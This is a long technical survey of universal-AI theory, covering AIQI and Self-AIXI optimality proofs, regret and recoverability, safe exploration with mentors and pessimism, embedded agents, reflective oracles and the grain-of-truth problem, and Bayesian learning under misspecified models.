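2. AIQI's choice is therefore nearly the best single action, assuming that it goes back to its usual policy afterwards.
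3. Its total gap is at most γ times the expected gap one step later, plus the small loss from the current action. Applying this repeatedly shrinks the unknown later gap. In the example, 39 applications reduce it to about 0.016, and rounding, the limited return length and random actions add at most 0.06 altogether.

The first part assumes realizability in a more demanding form than AIXI requires. Each predictor's class must contain the true distribution of AIQI's own returns. This distribution depends on the environment and on AIQI's policy, which itself depends on the predictors. A designer therefore cannot check the assumption from the environment alone. Kim and Lee show that it can hold with reflective oracles, a device for self-reference explained in the next section.

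AIQI learns the value of whatever policy produced its data, so it can learn to act suboptimally from another agent's behaviour. Suppose each round gives a reward of 1 if the player presses the first button every time, and a guaranteed 0.2 if the player starts with another button. A demonstrator who starts with the first button keeps pressing it to the end of the round only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with the first button is worth 0.1, so it prefers another button. A planner that knew the rules would press the first button every time and get 1. By the self-optimizing theorem, AIXI learns to act optimally from other agents' histories whenever some policy can do so in every environment in the class, but AIQI does not always.

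Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures. Both used context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many models that each use a limited stretch of recent data. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card poker game and a 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. With the same running time, AIQI did better on all three.

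AIQI's advantage comes largely from speed. It ran for 100,000 steps, while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for only 10,000 because planning takes so long. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation. The experiments do not test the theorem. In two of the tasks, AIQI used only nine return levels, so the theorem's conditions would require ε to be above 1. That bound would be uninformative, since the gap can never be larger than 1. The experiments do show that predicting returns is a way to act well on small problems with little computation.

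### A new proof for Self-AIXI

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI has a mixture of environments. It also has a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It combines the two mixtures to estimate the value of each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This avoids AIXI's search for the best action at every future step.

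Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's value in its mixture over environments converges to AIXI's, under additional assumptions about how well its estimates carry over to actions it does not take. Cole Wyeth pointed out in 2025 that these assumptions were unjustified. Kim and Lee remove them by making the agent take a random action with probability τ. Their reasoning for AIQI then shows that the modified agent is asymptotically ε-optimal, where ε depends on τ. The proof still requires the true environment to be in the mixture over environments and the agent's own policy to be in the mixture over policies.

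The new result improves on the earlier proof and also shows that the modified Self-AIXI approaches the true optimum, whereas an agent that only matched AIXI could stop exploring too early, as AIXI itself can. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) restates the 2023 result and claims that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment with positive prior weight, but Orseau's theorem contradicts this claim. The new proof does not cover the original Self-AIXI, which takes no random actions.

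### One action that decides everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it can still do, while regret compares it with the best it could have done from the start. The regret of a policy after m steps is the highest expected total of undiscounted reward that any policy could achieve in those steps, minus the expected total for this policy.

Two environments that Leike takes from Hutter show how different these standards are. In environment A, pressing red in the first step leads to reward 0 forever, and pressing green leads to reward 1 forever. In environment B, the buttons are swapped. The agent has no information before it chooses.

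| First action | Regret after m steps in A | Regret after m steps in B |
|---|---|---|
| red | m | 0 |
| green | 0 | m |
| either, with probability ½ | m/2 | m/2 |

Every deterministic policy has regret m in one of the two environments, and every random policy has regret of at least m/2 in one of them. No learning algorithm can improve on this, because the agent learns which environment it is in from the first percept, which comes only after the choice is irreversible. Yet every policy is strongly optimal in both environments, because all actions are equally good from the second step on, so the gap is 0.

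### When mistakes can be repaired

To guarantee low regret, one has to exclude such traps. Leike and colleagues do so with a condition called recoverability. Take the worst possible policy, follow it until step t, and then switch to the optimal policy. Compare the expected value from then on with that of an agent that followed the optimal policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference goes to 0 as t grows:

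sup_π | E^{π∗}_μ[ V∗_μ(h) ] − E^π_μ[ V∗_μ(h) ] | → 0

Here h is the history before step t, and π∗ is the optimal policy in μ. The first expectation is over the histories that π∗ produces, and the second is over those that π produces. The supremum picks out the policy that does the most harm.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose an agent can always undo its mistakes in ten steps, but earns nothing during them. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, those steps always make up 9.6% of the remaining discount weight, so the difference in value may never vanish. If step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows over time, and the ten steps make up about 4.9% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. With any growing horizon, every POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can get from each state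 to every other.

Leike and colleagues prove that a policy has sublinear regret, meaning that its regret divided by m goes to 0, under these conditions:

- The policy is asymptotically optimal in mean.
- The environment is recoverable.
- The discount weights are positive and never increase.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The agent's horizon must grow more slowly than its age, because an agent whose horizon is proportional to its age might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring. In recoverable environments, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the discount function meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't give a rate at which the average regret falls.

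The converse is false. Suppose one arm always gives reward 1 and another always gives 0. An agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps. Yet under geometric discounting, its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value at each of those steps, so it is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows μ can have linear regret. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards is worth 0.5, while a reward of 0.4 at every step is worth 0.4. The optimal agent takes the single reward, and by step 1,000 it has collected 399 less than the steady reward would have given it. The loss comes from discounting, because the agent has nothing to learn.

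### How many mistakes a finite class allows

Asymptotic results leave open whether an agent needs a thousand steps or 10¹⁰⁰. For a finite class of environments, one can bound the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum. This is easy for the optimistic agent if the environments are deterministic. Whenever its value is more than ε below the optimum, a percept must contradict its current candidate within one effective horizon, since otherwise the agent would receive the predicted reward. Each of the N − 1 wrong candidates can therefore cause at most one horizon of such steps. With ten candidates, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, there are at most 9 · 459 = 4,131 of them.

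Random environments are harder, because one percept rarely rules out a candidate. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Peter Sunehag treated them in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013). With N candidates, their algorithm is nearly optimal at all but a limited number of steps. With high probability, that number is at most about N · (log N)² times a factor that depends on the discounting and the desired accuracy and confidence. Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies this bound by 4,000. They also proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

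The near-linear dependence on N is a problem for large classes. The combination lock described earlier, for example, gives a class of about a billion environments, one for each code. For infinite classes, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag identify compactness as the key condition for a bound that holds across the whole class. Leike and colleagues likewise think concrete rates are unlikely for very large, non-compact classes.

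An agent can satisfy even a good bound of this kind and still fall into a trap. In the pair of environments above, an agent that presses the wrong button is suboptimal only at the first step, so it counts as making one mistake, even though its regret after m steps is m.

### Does thorough exploration destroy the agent?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent counts as strongly optimal even if it destroys itself in the first step. A more serious objection is that the standard may require an agent to destroy itself. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore all the traps "because they might contain hidden treasure".

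Michael Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this remark into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). They proved that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They assume, roughly, that the true environment does not let the agent approach the maximum possible reward forever.

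An agent receives a reward of 0.9 at every step and can pull a lever that ends all reward. However long it has left the lever alone, the class contains an environment that matches everything so far but in which pulling the lever now would give a reward of 1 at every step forever. An agent that stopped considering the lever would fall 0.1 short of optimal in that environment. To be optimal there too, the agent must keep its chance of pulling the lever high enough that it eventually does so. It avoids this only if something puts the lever out of its reach, and the same argument applies to every other irreversible action.

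Because AIQI explores at random, with two actions and τ = 0.001 it chooses the dangerous lever with a probability of at least 0.0005 at each step, and so pulls the lever within 2,000 steps on average. Afterwards its gap is 0, and the theorem about its optimality still holds.

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI never pulls the lever if it strongly suspects a trap. This violates asymptotic optimality, but it saves the agent if the suspicion is right. Whether such caution is sensible or dogmatic depends on the prior, and the agent cannot safely find out by itself.

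### Mentors and pessimism

One response is to let the agent learn about dangerous actions from a mentor who already knows how to avoid them. In the pair of two-button environments, a single demonstration would be enough.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose such an agent, Mentee, in the 2021 paper. It explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a reckless mentor can still lead the agent into a trap, and a timid one may never show it the best rewards.

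Vanessa Kosoy proves a regret bound in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for a form of Thompson sampling that lets an advisor choose the action when the agent can't be sure its own choice is safe. The bound allows traps and requires no restarts, but it assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. The result is much narrower than those for general environments, because it covers only MDPs with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount rate.

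Cohen and Hutter make the agent itself cautious in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined posterior weight exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy whose worst value among them is highest. Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 forever under one model, with weight 0.95, and ends all reward under another, with weight 0.05. Leaving the lever alone is worth 0.9 under both. A Bayesian agent pulls the lever because it expects 0.95. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.99 considers both models and leaves the lever alone, but with β = 0.9 it considers only the more probable model and pulls the lever.

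Since pessimism discourages exploration, this agent sometimes defers to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to 0. With a high enough β, the agent is also unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has not happened before.

The explanation is similar to that of the dogmatic prior. As long as an event has never happened, no data can distinguish a candidate environment from an otherwise identical one in which the event ends all reward. If such environments have enough weight in the class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes one into account. This kind of belief can make AIXI useless, but here it restricts the agent to events that have already happened, and the mentor determines the range of those events.

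The agent must be more pessimistic when the true environment μ has a lower prior weight. In μ, the expected value of 1/w(μ | h) never rises, so the probability that the posterior weight of μ ever falls to a twentieth of its prior weight is at most 5%. If the prior weight is 0.01, the posterior weight stays above 0.0005 with a probability of at least 95%. As long as it does, a threshold of 0.9995 keeps μ among the candidates the agent considers, and the agent's worst-case estimate of a policy's value is never higher than the true value. If μ has no prior weight, no threshold below 1 can guarantee this, and the agent may be confident about a lever that none of its candidates describes correctly.

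## When the environment contains the agent or its equals

For AIXI, realizability requires that some program can approximate the true environment's probabilities from below. This assumption can be mild or impossible to satisfy, depending largely on whether the environment contains the agent or others like it.

### Is the real world in AIXI's class?

Leike considers the assumption weak because known physics appears to be computable. Demski and Garrabrant argue that AIXI assumes all possible algorithms are computable but doesn't assume the world is, because the bound on its log loss holds whatever produces the data. If a star flickered according to an incomputable law, AIXI would still predict the flicker about as well as any program could.

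This bound covers only predictions. The existing optimality results for actions all assume realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant say it is unknown whether AIXI performs well when that assumption fails.

### An agent smaller than its world

Their main objection concerns size and has little to do with incomputable physics. AIXI is far larger than any environment it learns about, whereas a robot's computer has to fit inside the room it models. A complete model of the room would include a complete model of the computer, and that part alone would take up the whole computer.

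One reply is that a small agent can store a short description of a large world, such as its physical laws and initial state. Demski and Garrabrant grant this. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to each percept, and a small agent may be unable to calculate it. It then doesn't know how much weight the hypothesis should gain or lose. Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. An ideal Bayesian has none, because it knows all the consequences.

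The dispute is therefore about what it means for an agent to have a hypothesis. Realizability can hold even for a small agent if having a hypothesis only means having a description of it, but generally fails if the agent must also be able to calculate the hypothesis's predictions, which the guarantees in the previous sections require. Treating each newly proved theorem as further evidence does not help, because no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so the prior contains no correct hypothesis and the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth.

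Researchers who study continual learning also assume that the agent is smaller than its world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent that has to choose what information to take in, keep and discard. Earlier work usually imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computation by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of the world.

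Conway's Game of Life is an example of an environment that can contain the agent. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite group of cells can run an agent. For that agent, the rest of the grid is a POMDP with infinitely many states. The agent's memory is finite, so there is always some behaviour it cannot produce. An agent with three bits of memory, for example, has eight internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps, so it cannot press a button exactly once every nine steps.

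Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent in a big world is suboptimal if it stops learning, but the proof covers only agents that maximize interactivity, their measure of how much the agent's past behaviour helps to predict complex future behaviour. An agent that seeks ordinary reward may have nothing left to learn. If one button always gives reward 1, the agent can press it forever, however big the world is.

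The big-world argument is compatible with Leike's. A Game of Life grid that starts with finitely many black cells is computable, so the environment it forms for an agent is in AIXI's hypothesis class. But AIXI is incomputable, so no group of cells can run it, and AIXI's hypotheses can include this world only because AIXI is outside it.

### Two AIXIs playing matching pennies

Realizability fails when the environment contains a second AIXI, even in a simple game. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets a reward of 1 if they differ. The loser gets 0. Player 1's environment consists of the game's rules and player 2's policy. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable but its policy is not, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside AIXI's class. If both players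 are AIXI, each therefore gives its true environment a weight of 0.

A simpler version of the game shows that the problem is not specific to AIXI. Suppose both players know the rules, see each other's past moves and care only about the current round. Each has a mixture over the other's possible policies and always makes the move that seems more likely to win, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

The loser of a round must have given the other player's actual move a probability of at most ½, since otherwise the loser would have made the winning move. Each round has a loser, so each round at least halves the product of two probabilities, the one player 1 gave to all of player 2's moves so far and the one player 2 gave to all of player 1's.

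Suppose each player's policy has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the other's mixture. Both policies are deterministic, so by dominance each mixture always assigns the other player's actions a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the product of the two probabilities is at least 2⁻²⁰⁰. But after 201 rounds the product would have to be below 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any positive weights, so at least one player must have given the other's policy zero weight.

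This argument does not determine what two AIXIs would do, because AIXI plans beyond the current round and does not start out knowing the rules. The log-loss bound still applies, so in the long run each would predict its rewards about as well as a fair coin does, or better. But the theorems on merging and on-policy value convergence no longer apply, and Meulemans and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the two agents will approach an equilibrium.

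### The grain-of-truth problem

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round of matching pennies is for both players to choose each side with probability ½.

Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 how players could reach such an equilibrium by learning. In an infinitely repeated game where everyone sees everyone's moves, Bayesian players eventually come close to ε-Nash play if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use.

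The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on that player's beliefs about the others. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small class that contains these best replies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player always earns more by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains strategies that cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, or defect forever as soon as the other player does. A player who is nearly sure that the other will first defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, and this reply is also in the class.

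Adding even one strategy to such a class can leave the Bayes-optimal reply outside it. This happens with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Adding the missing reply changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's reply, which may also be missing. The class of all strategies contains every reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior gives each strategy positive weight.

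John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
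- Each player always has a reply in the class that is within ε of the best.

The conflict is easiest to see if player 1 has a deterministic reply. Swapping heads and tails in this reply gives a policy for player 2 that makes the opposite move every time, so player 1 loses every round. But the class contains that policy, so player 1 should learn to predict it and win almost every round.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

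If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither finishes, because player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's again. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed solving this by letting every program consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult the same oracle. Ordinary oracles cannot do this. For example, an oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs cannot solve it for programs that use that oracle.

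A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a probability p. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, require two things of the answer:

P(T outputs 1 | x) > p ⇒ the oracle returns 1

P(T outputs 0 | x) > 1 − p ⇒ the oracle returns 0

If T always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must therefore answer correctly whenever the true probability differs from p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or choose at random.

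The oracle must be able to randomize its answers because a program can query it about the program's own output and then output the opposite. Suppose a program T queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns 1 and 1 if the oracle returns 0. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is greater than ½, T outputs 1 with a probability below ½. The oracle must then always return 0, so q would have to be 0.
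- If q is less than ½, T outputs 1 with a probability above ½. The oracle must then always return 1, so q would have to be 1.
- If q is exactly ½, T outputs 1 with probability ½. The oracle may then return either answer, and there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore give each of the two answers to this query with probability 1/2, just as each player in matching pennies chooses heads or tails with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.

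A program can find the probability of an output by querying the oracle repeatedly. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle returns 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.25 and 0 for p = 0.375. Ten such queries give the probability to within 0.001.

The oracle also handles programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return 1 for every p below 0.6 and 0 for every p above 0.7. Between these values it may return either, so a search over p ends between 0.6 and 0.7. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 10% between the two outputs.

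Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof does not construct one. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm whose provisional answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. At stage k, it assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries in multiples of 2^(−k), runs the programs for k steps, and checks the two rules. If no refinement of the earlier answers passes the check, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, so every answer converges, but nobody can tell from the output how close an answer is to its limit. This kind of oracle cannot solve the halting problem because its random answers provide too little information.

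### A class that contains its own Bayesian agents

Leike and colleagues replace AIXI's class with all the environments that a program can compute using one fixed reflective oracle, which also fills any gaps in their probabilities. This class includes every computable environment. It solves the grain-of-truth problem in four steps:

1. A program with the oracle can compute the Bayesian mixture over the class, so the mixture is itself in the class.
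2. A program with the oracle can also approximate the optimal value of each action in the mixture to any accuracy.
3. The oracle can use these values to choose a best action, even if there is a tie.
4. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore computable with the oracle, so the class contains computable games in which the other players are Bayesian agents of this kind.

The third step needs the oracle because no finite accuracy can establish that two values are equal. For two actions α and β, Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

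½ · (Q∗(α) − Q∗(β) + 1)

where Q∗ is the optimal value of taking each action now. The policy asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns 1 and the policy takes α. If they are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may choose at random. This does no harm, because both actions are equally good.

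Ties also lead Bayesian players to use random strategies, even though none of them has a reason to randomize. Suppose a player of matching pennies cares only about the current round and thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Both moves then have the same value, so the oracle chooses between them. Its random answers can keep the other player's forecast at ½ as well. The counting argument against deterministic players then fails, because a forecast of ½ can be exactly right even though someone loses each round.

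The class avoids Nachbar's result because it violates his condition on deterministic strategies. If all the programs are numbered, a policy can query the oracle in step t for the action that program t is more likely to take, and then take the other one. Every deterministic policy in the class corresponds to some program, so it eventually takes an action that this contrary policy takes with probability 0.

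Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle in 2001. If one adds a small random number to each payoff, two moves almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players then stop randomizing and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that a class whose members can be numbered cannot contain payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle's freedom to fill gaps can create exact ties. This answers the mathematical objection, but the solution relies on exact ties, which arbitrary small changes to the payoffs would remove.

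### From prediction to equilibrium

Agents that give each other's policies positive weight can learn to predict one another, but whether they also learn to play well depends on whether they know the game.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players reach approximate equilibria in known games that repeat infinitely and have computable payoffs. They assume that all players see each other's moves and have beliefs that cover every strategy computable with the shared oracle. With probability 1, the players' behavior eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds approach the strategy of choosing each side with probability ½. Leike and colleagues had suggested such a result in 2016, but did not construct the class of strategies it needs. They also thought the players had to know that the others were Bayesian, which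 Wyeth and colleagues show is unnecessary.

In an unknown game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that Bayesian agents reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is another player. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always chooses heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. A dogmatic prior makes each agent expect to lose all future reward if it departs from its pattern, so neither ever does. Their play is far from an equilibrium, since player 1 could win every round by always choosing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

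Thompson samplers avoid this failure because they keep exploring. They are asymptotically optimal in mean in the class built from the oracle, which contains each player's true environment even if the other players are Thompson samplers too. The expected gap between each player's value and the best achievable value therefore goes to 0. Because the gap is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that for every ε > 0, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best reply converges to 1. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat.

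The players learn good replies only for the histories that occur, so their policies may be far from optimal after a move that nobody makes. If an early mistake has trapped all the players, any behaviour counts as an equilibrium, because asymptotic optimality depends only on what they can still achieve.

The theorem by Wyeth and colleagues also requires prior weights that add up to 1 and that a program with the oracle can approximate to any chosen accuracy. AIXI's weights of 2^(−K(ν)) can add up to less than 1, so a sampler that used them might fail to draw any environment. It is unclear how to fix this with the oracle.

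The most questionable assumption is that all players use the same reflective oracle. Different reflective oracles can fill the gaps in a program's output differently, so a policy that is computable with one may not be computable with another. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify for humans, but speculate that it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind.

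### Agents that predict their own actions

All these agents still treat their own actions as coming from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, an agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the whole history, including its own actions. The agent therefore treats each action as evidence about which program is running the world.

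Researchers had often assumed that such an agent would fail because its planner is incomputable, which puts its actions outside its model class. Wyeth and Hutter test this in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions. In their example, each percept copies the latest action. AIXI's usual mixture learns this rule with a finite total error. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor gives all the correct percepts a combined probability that goes to 0, so it never becomes permanently confident in the rule.

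Rescaling the predictor's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 solves this problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, no matter who chooses the actions. They leave open whether it also learns random environments. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful action sequences itself, so these sequences show a weakness in its predictor but don't show that the agent behaves badly.

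Meulemans and colleagues also predict actions and percepts together, but they restore the grain of truth. Their agents use a mixture over "universes", each of which includes the agent's policy and its environment. The class contains the true universe if the designer builds it with a reflective oracle or with their alternative, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can consult.

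An agent can act differently if it predicts its own actions. Suppose two similar agents play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's expects more from defecting, whatever probability it gives to the other's cooperation. Suppose instead the agent believes the other will make the same move with probability 0.9. If it treats its own choice as evidence, it expects 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 from cooperating and 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, a preference for short programs encourages such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

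If the grain-of-truth condition holds, these agents converge to approximate equilibria relative to their own beliefs. For the equilibria to reflect the agents' true similarities, further conditions must hold. An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong, as AIXI's can.

Self-prediction also creates a problem when an agent is certain it will not take an action. The agent cannot calculate what would follow from that action, because the conditional probability is 0 divided by 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to give every history a positive probability. This makes the calculation possible, but Demski and Garrabrant show why the answer may still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to end badly, so it keeps going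 left.

| Work | Assumption it removes | Assumption it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | the environment contains no agent as powerful as the learner | all agents share one reflective oracle |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Bayesian players in a known game must know that the others are Bayesian | all players share one reflective oracle |
| Wyeth and Hutter | the agent's actions need no explanation within its model of the world | the model class contains only sequences that ordinary programs can generate |
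| Meulemans and colleagues | the agent's policy is separate from the world | the true universe, including the agent, is in the class |

All four lines of work also retain the assumption of unlimited computation. The agents built with reflective oracles can model their equals, but they still know every consequence of their beliefs, so they don't solve Demski and Garrabrant's problem of an agent smaller than its world. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat chances to improve itself, since its computing power is already unlimited.

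Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a more radical proposal in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, and the environment can change those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory defines an agent's intelligence through a super-intelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside the world, a position no agent inside the world can take.

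## What a Bayesian planner does when every model is wrong

An agent that is smaller than its world has only models that are wrong in some respect. The bound on the mixture's log loss still holds, but it does not cover predictions about the results of actions the agent doesn't take. How well the agent plans depends on which wrong model it comes to believe, and its own behaviour can influence which one it believes.

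### The closest candidate

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 how a posterior behaves when no candidate model is true. In the simplest case, the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the agent's actions do not affect them. The posterior then concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. Ghosh (2025) points out in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* that this set of candidates does not depend on the prior.

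Two candidates are enough to show why. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm of this ratio approaches the difference between their relative entropies D, so after t steps

w(ν₁ | h) / w(ν₂ | h) ≈ w(ν₁) / w(ν₂) · exp( t · [D(ν₂) − D(ν₁)] )

If ν₁ is closer to the truth, the exponent grows without limit and the prior odds soon stop mattering.

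The closest candidate in this sense may not be the one that leads to the best decision. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise pays nothing, and the agent's only candidates put this probability at 0.55 and 0.99. The second is nearer to 0.8, but its relative entropy is 0.43 nats per play, against 0.14 for the first, because it gives each failure a probability of only 0.01. After 100 plays, the odds in favour of 0.55 are typically more than a trillion to one. If the agent can then choose between the machine and a safe reward of 0.7, it takes the safe reward and loses 0.1 per step on average, whereas the 0.99 candidate would have led it to choose the machine.

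If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) gives the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 for heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads or tails is normal, and it makes the odds about 5 · 10⁴⁷ to one. The agent is therefore almost certain of one candidate most of the time, but it keeps switching between the two.

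Misspecification can also be harmless. In one of Ghosh's examples, a quantity keeps a fixed share of its value at each step and receives a random shock. The agent assumes the shocks follow a bell curve, but their true distribution has two humps. If the humps balance around zero, the agent still learns the correct share, although it never learns the shape of the shock distribution.

### When behaviour selects the data

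An agent that acts doesn't receive draws from one fixed distribution. Its data depend on its actions, so the closeness of a candidate does too. In an environment where the next percept depends only on the latest observation o and action a, let m(o, a) be the share of steps in which that pair occurs. The error of a candidate ν is then a weighted relative entropy:

K(m, ν) = Σ_{o,a} m(o, a) · Σₑ μ(e | o, a) · ln( μ(e | o, a) / ν(e | o, a) )

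Each pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the agent's experience, so a pair that never occurs doesn't count. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends Berk's result to this case for repeated decisions in which the true consequences depend only on the current action. The posterior concentrates on candidates whose error is close to the smallest possible, given how frequently the agent has taken each action so far, even if those frequencies never converge.

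A small example shows what can go wrong. Action A always gives a reward of 0.4. Action B gives a reward of 1 if the previous action was also B, and 0 otherwise. In the agent's models, the reward depends only on the current action, so each model assigns a single probability b to B giving a reward of 1. The agent takes the action with the higher expected reward, except that in 10% of steps it picks one of the two at random, so it takes the action with the lower expected reward in 5% of steps.

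While the agent favours A, only 5% of its B actions follow another B, so B is rewarded only 5% of the time and the closest model has b = 0.05. B then looks worse than A, which gives 0.4, so the agent keeps favouring A. While the agent favours B, 95% of its B actions follow another B. The closest model then has b = 0.95, so the agent keeps favouring B.

| | Agent favours A | Agent favours B |
|---|---|---|
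| Share of steps with action B | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Apparent value of B | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average reward per step | 0.3825 | 0.9225 |
| Error of the closest model, in nats per step | 0.010 | 0.189 |

The agent earns more than twice as much with the second habit, but it can't tell this from its beliefs. With either habit, the closest model predicts the agent's own average reward exactly. When the agent mostly chooses A, this prediction is 0.95 · 0.4 + 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.3825. An agent that rarely tries B also rarely sees the rewards that don't fit its models, so the models fit the data much better under the worse habit, and anyone who judged the agent by its prediction errors would prefer that habit.

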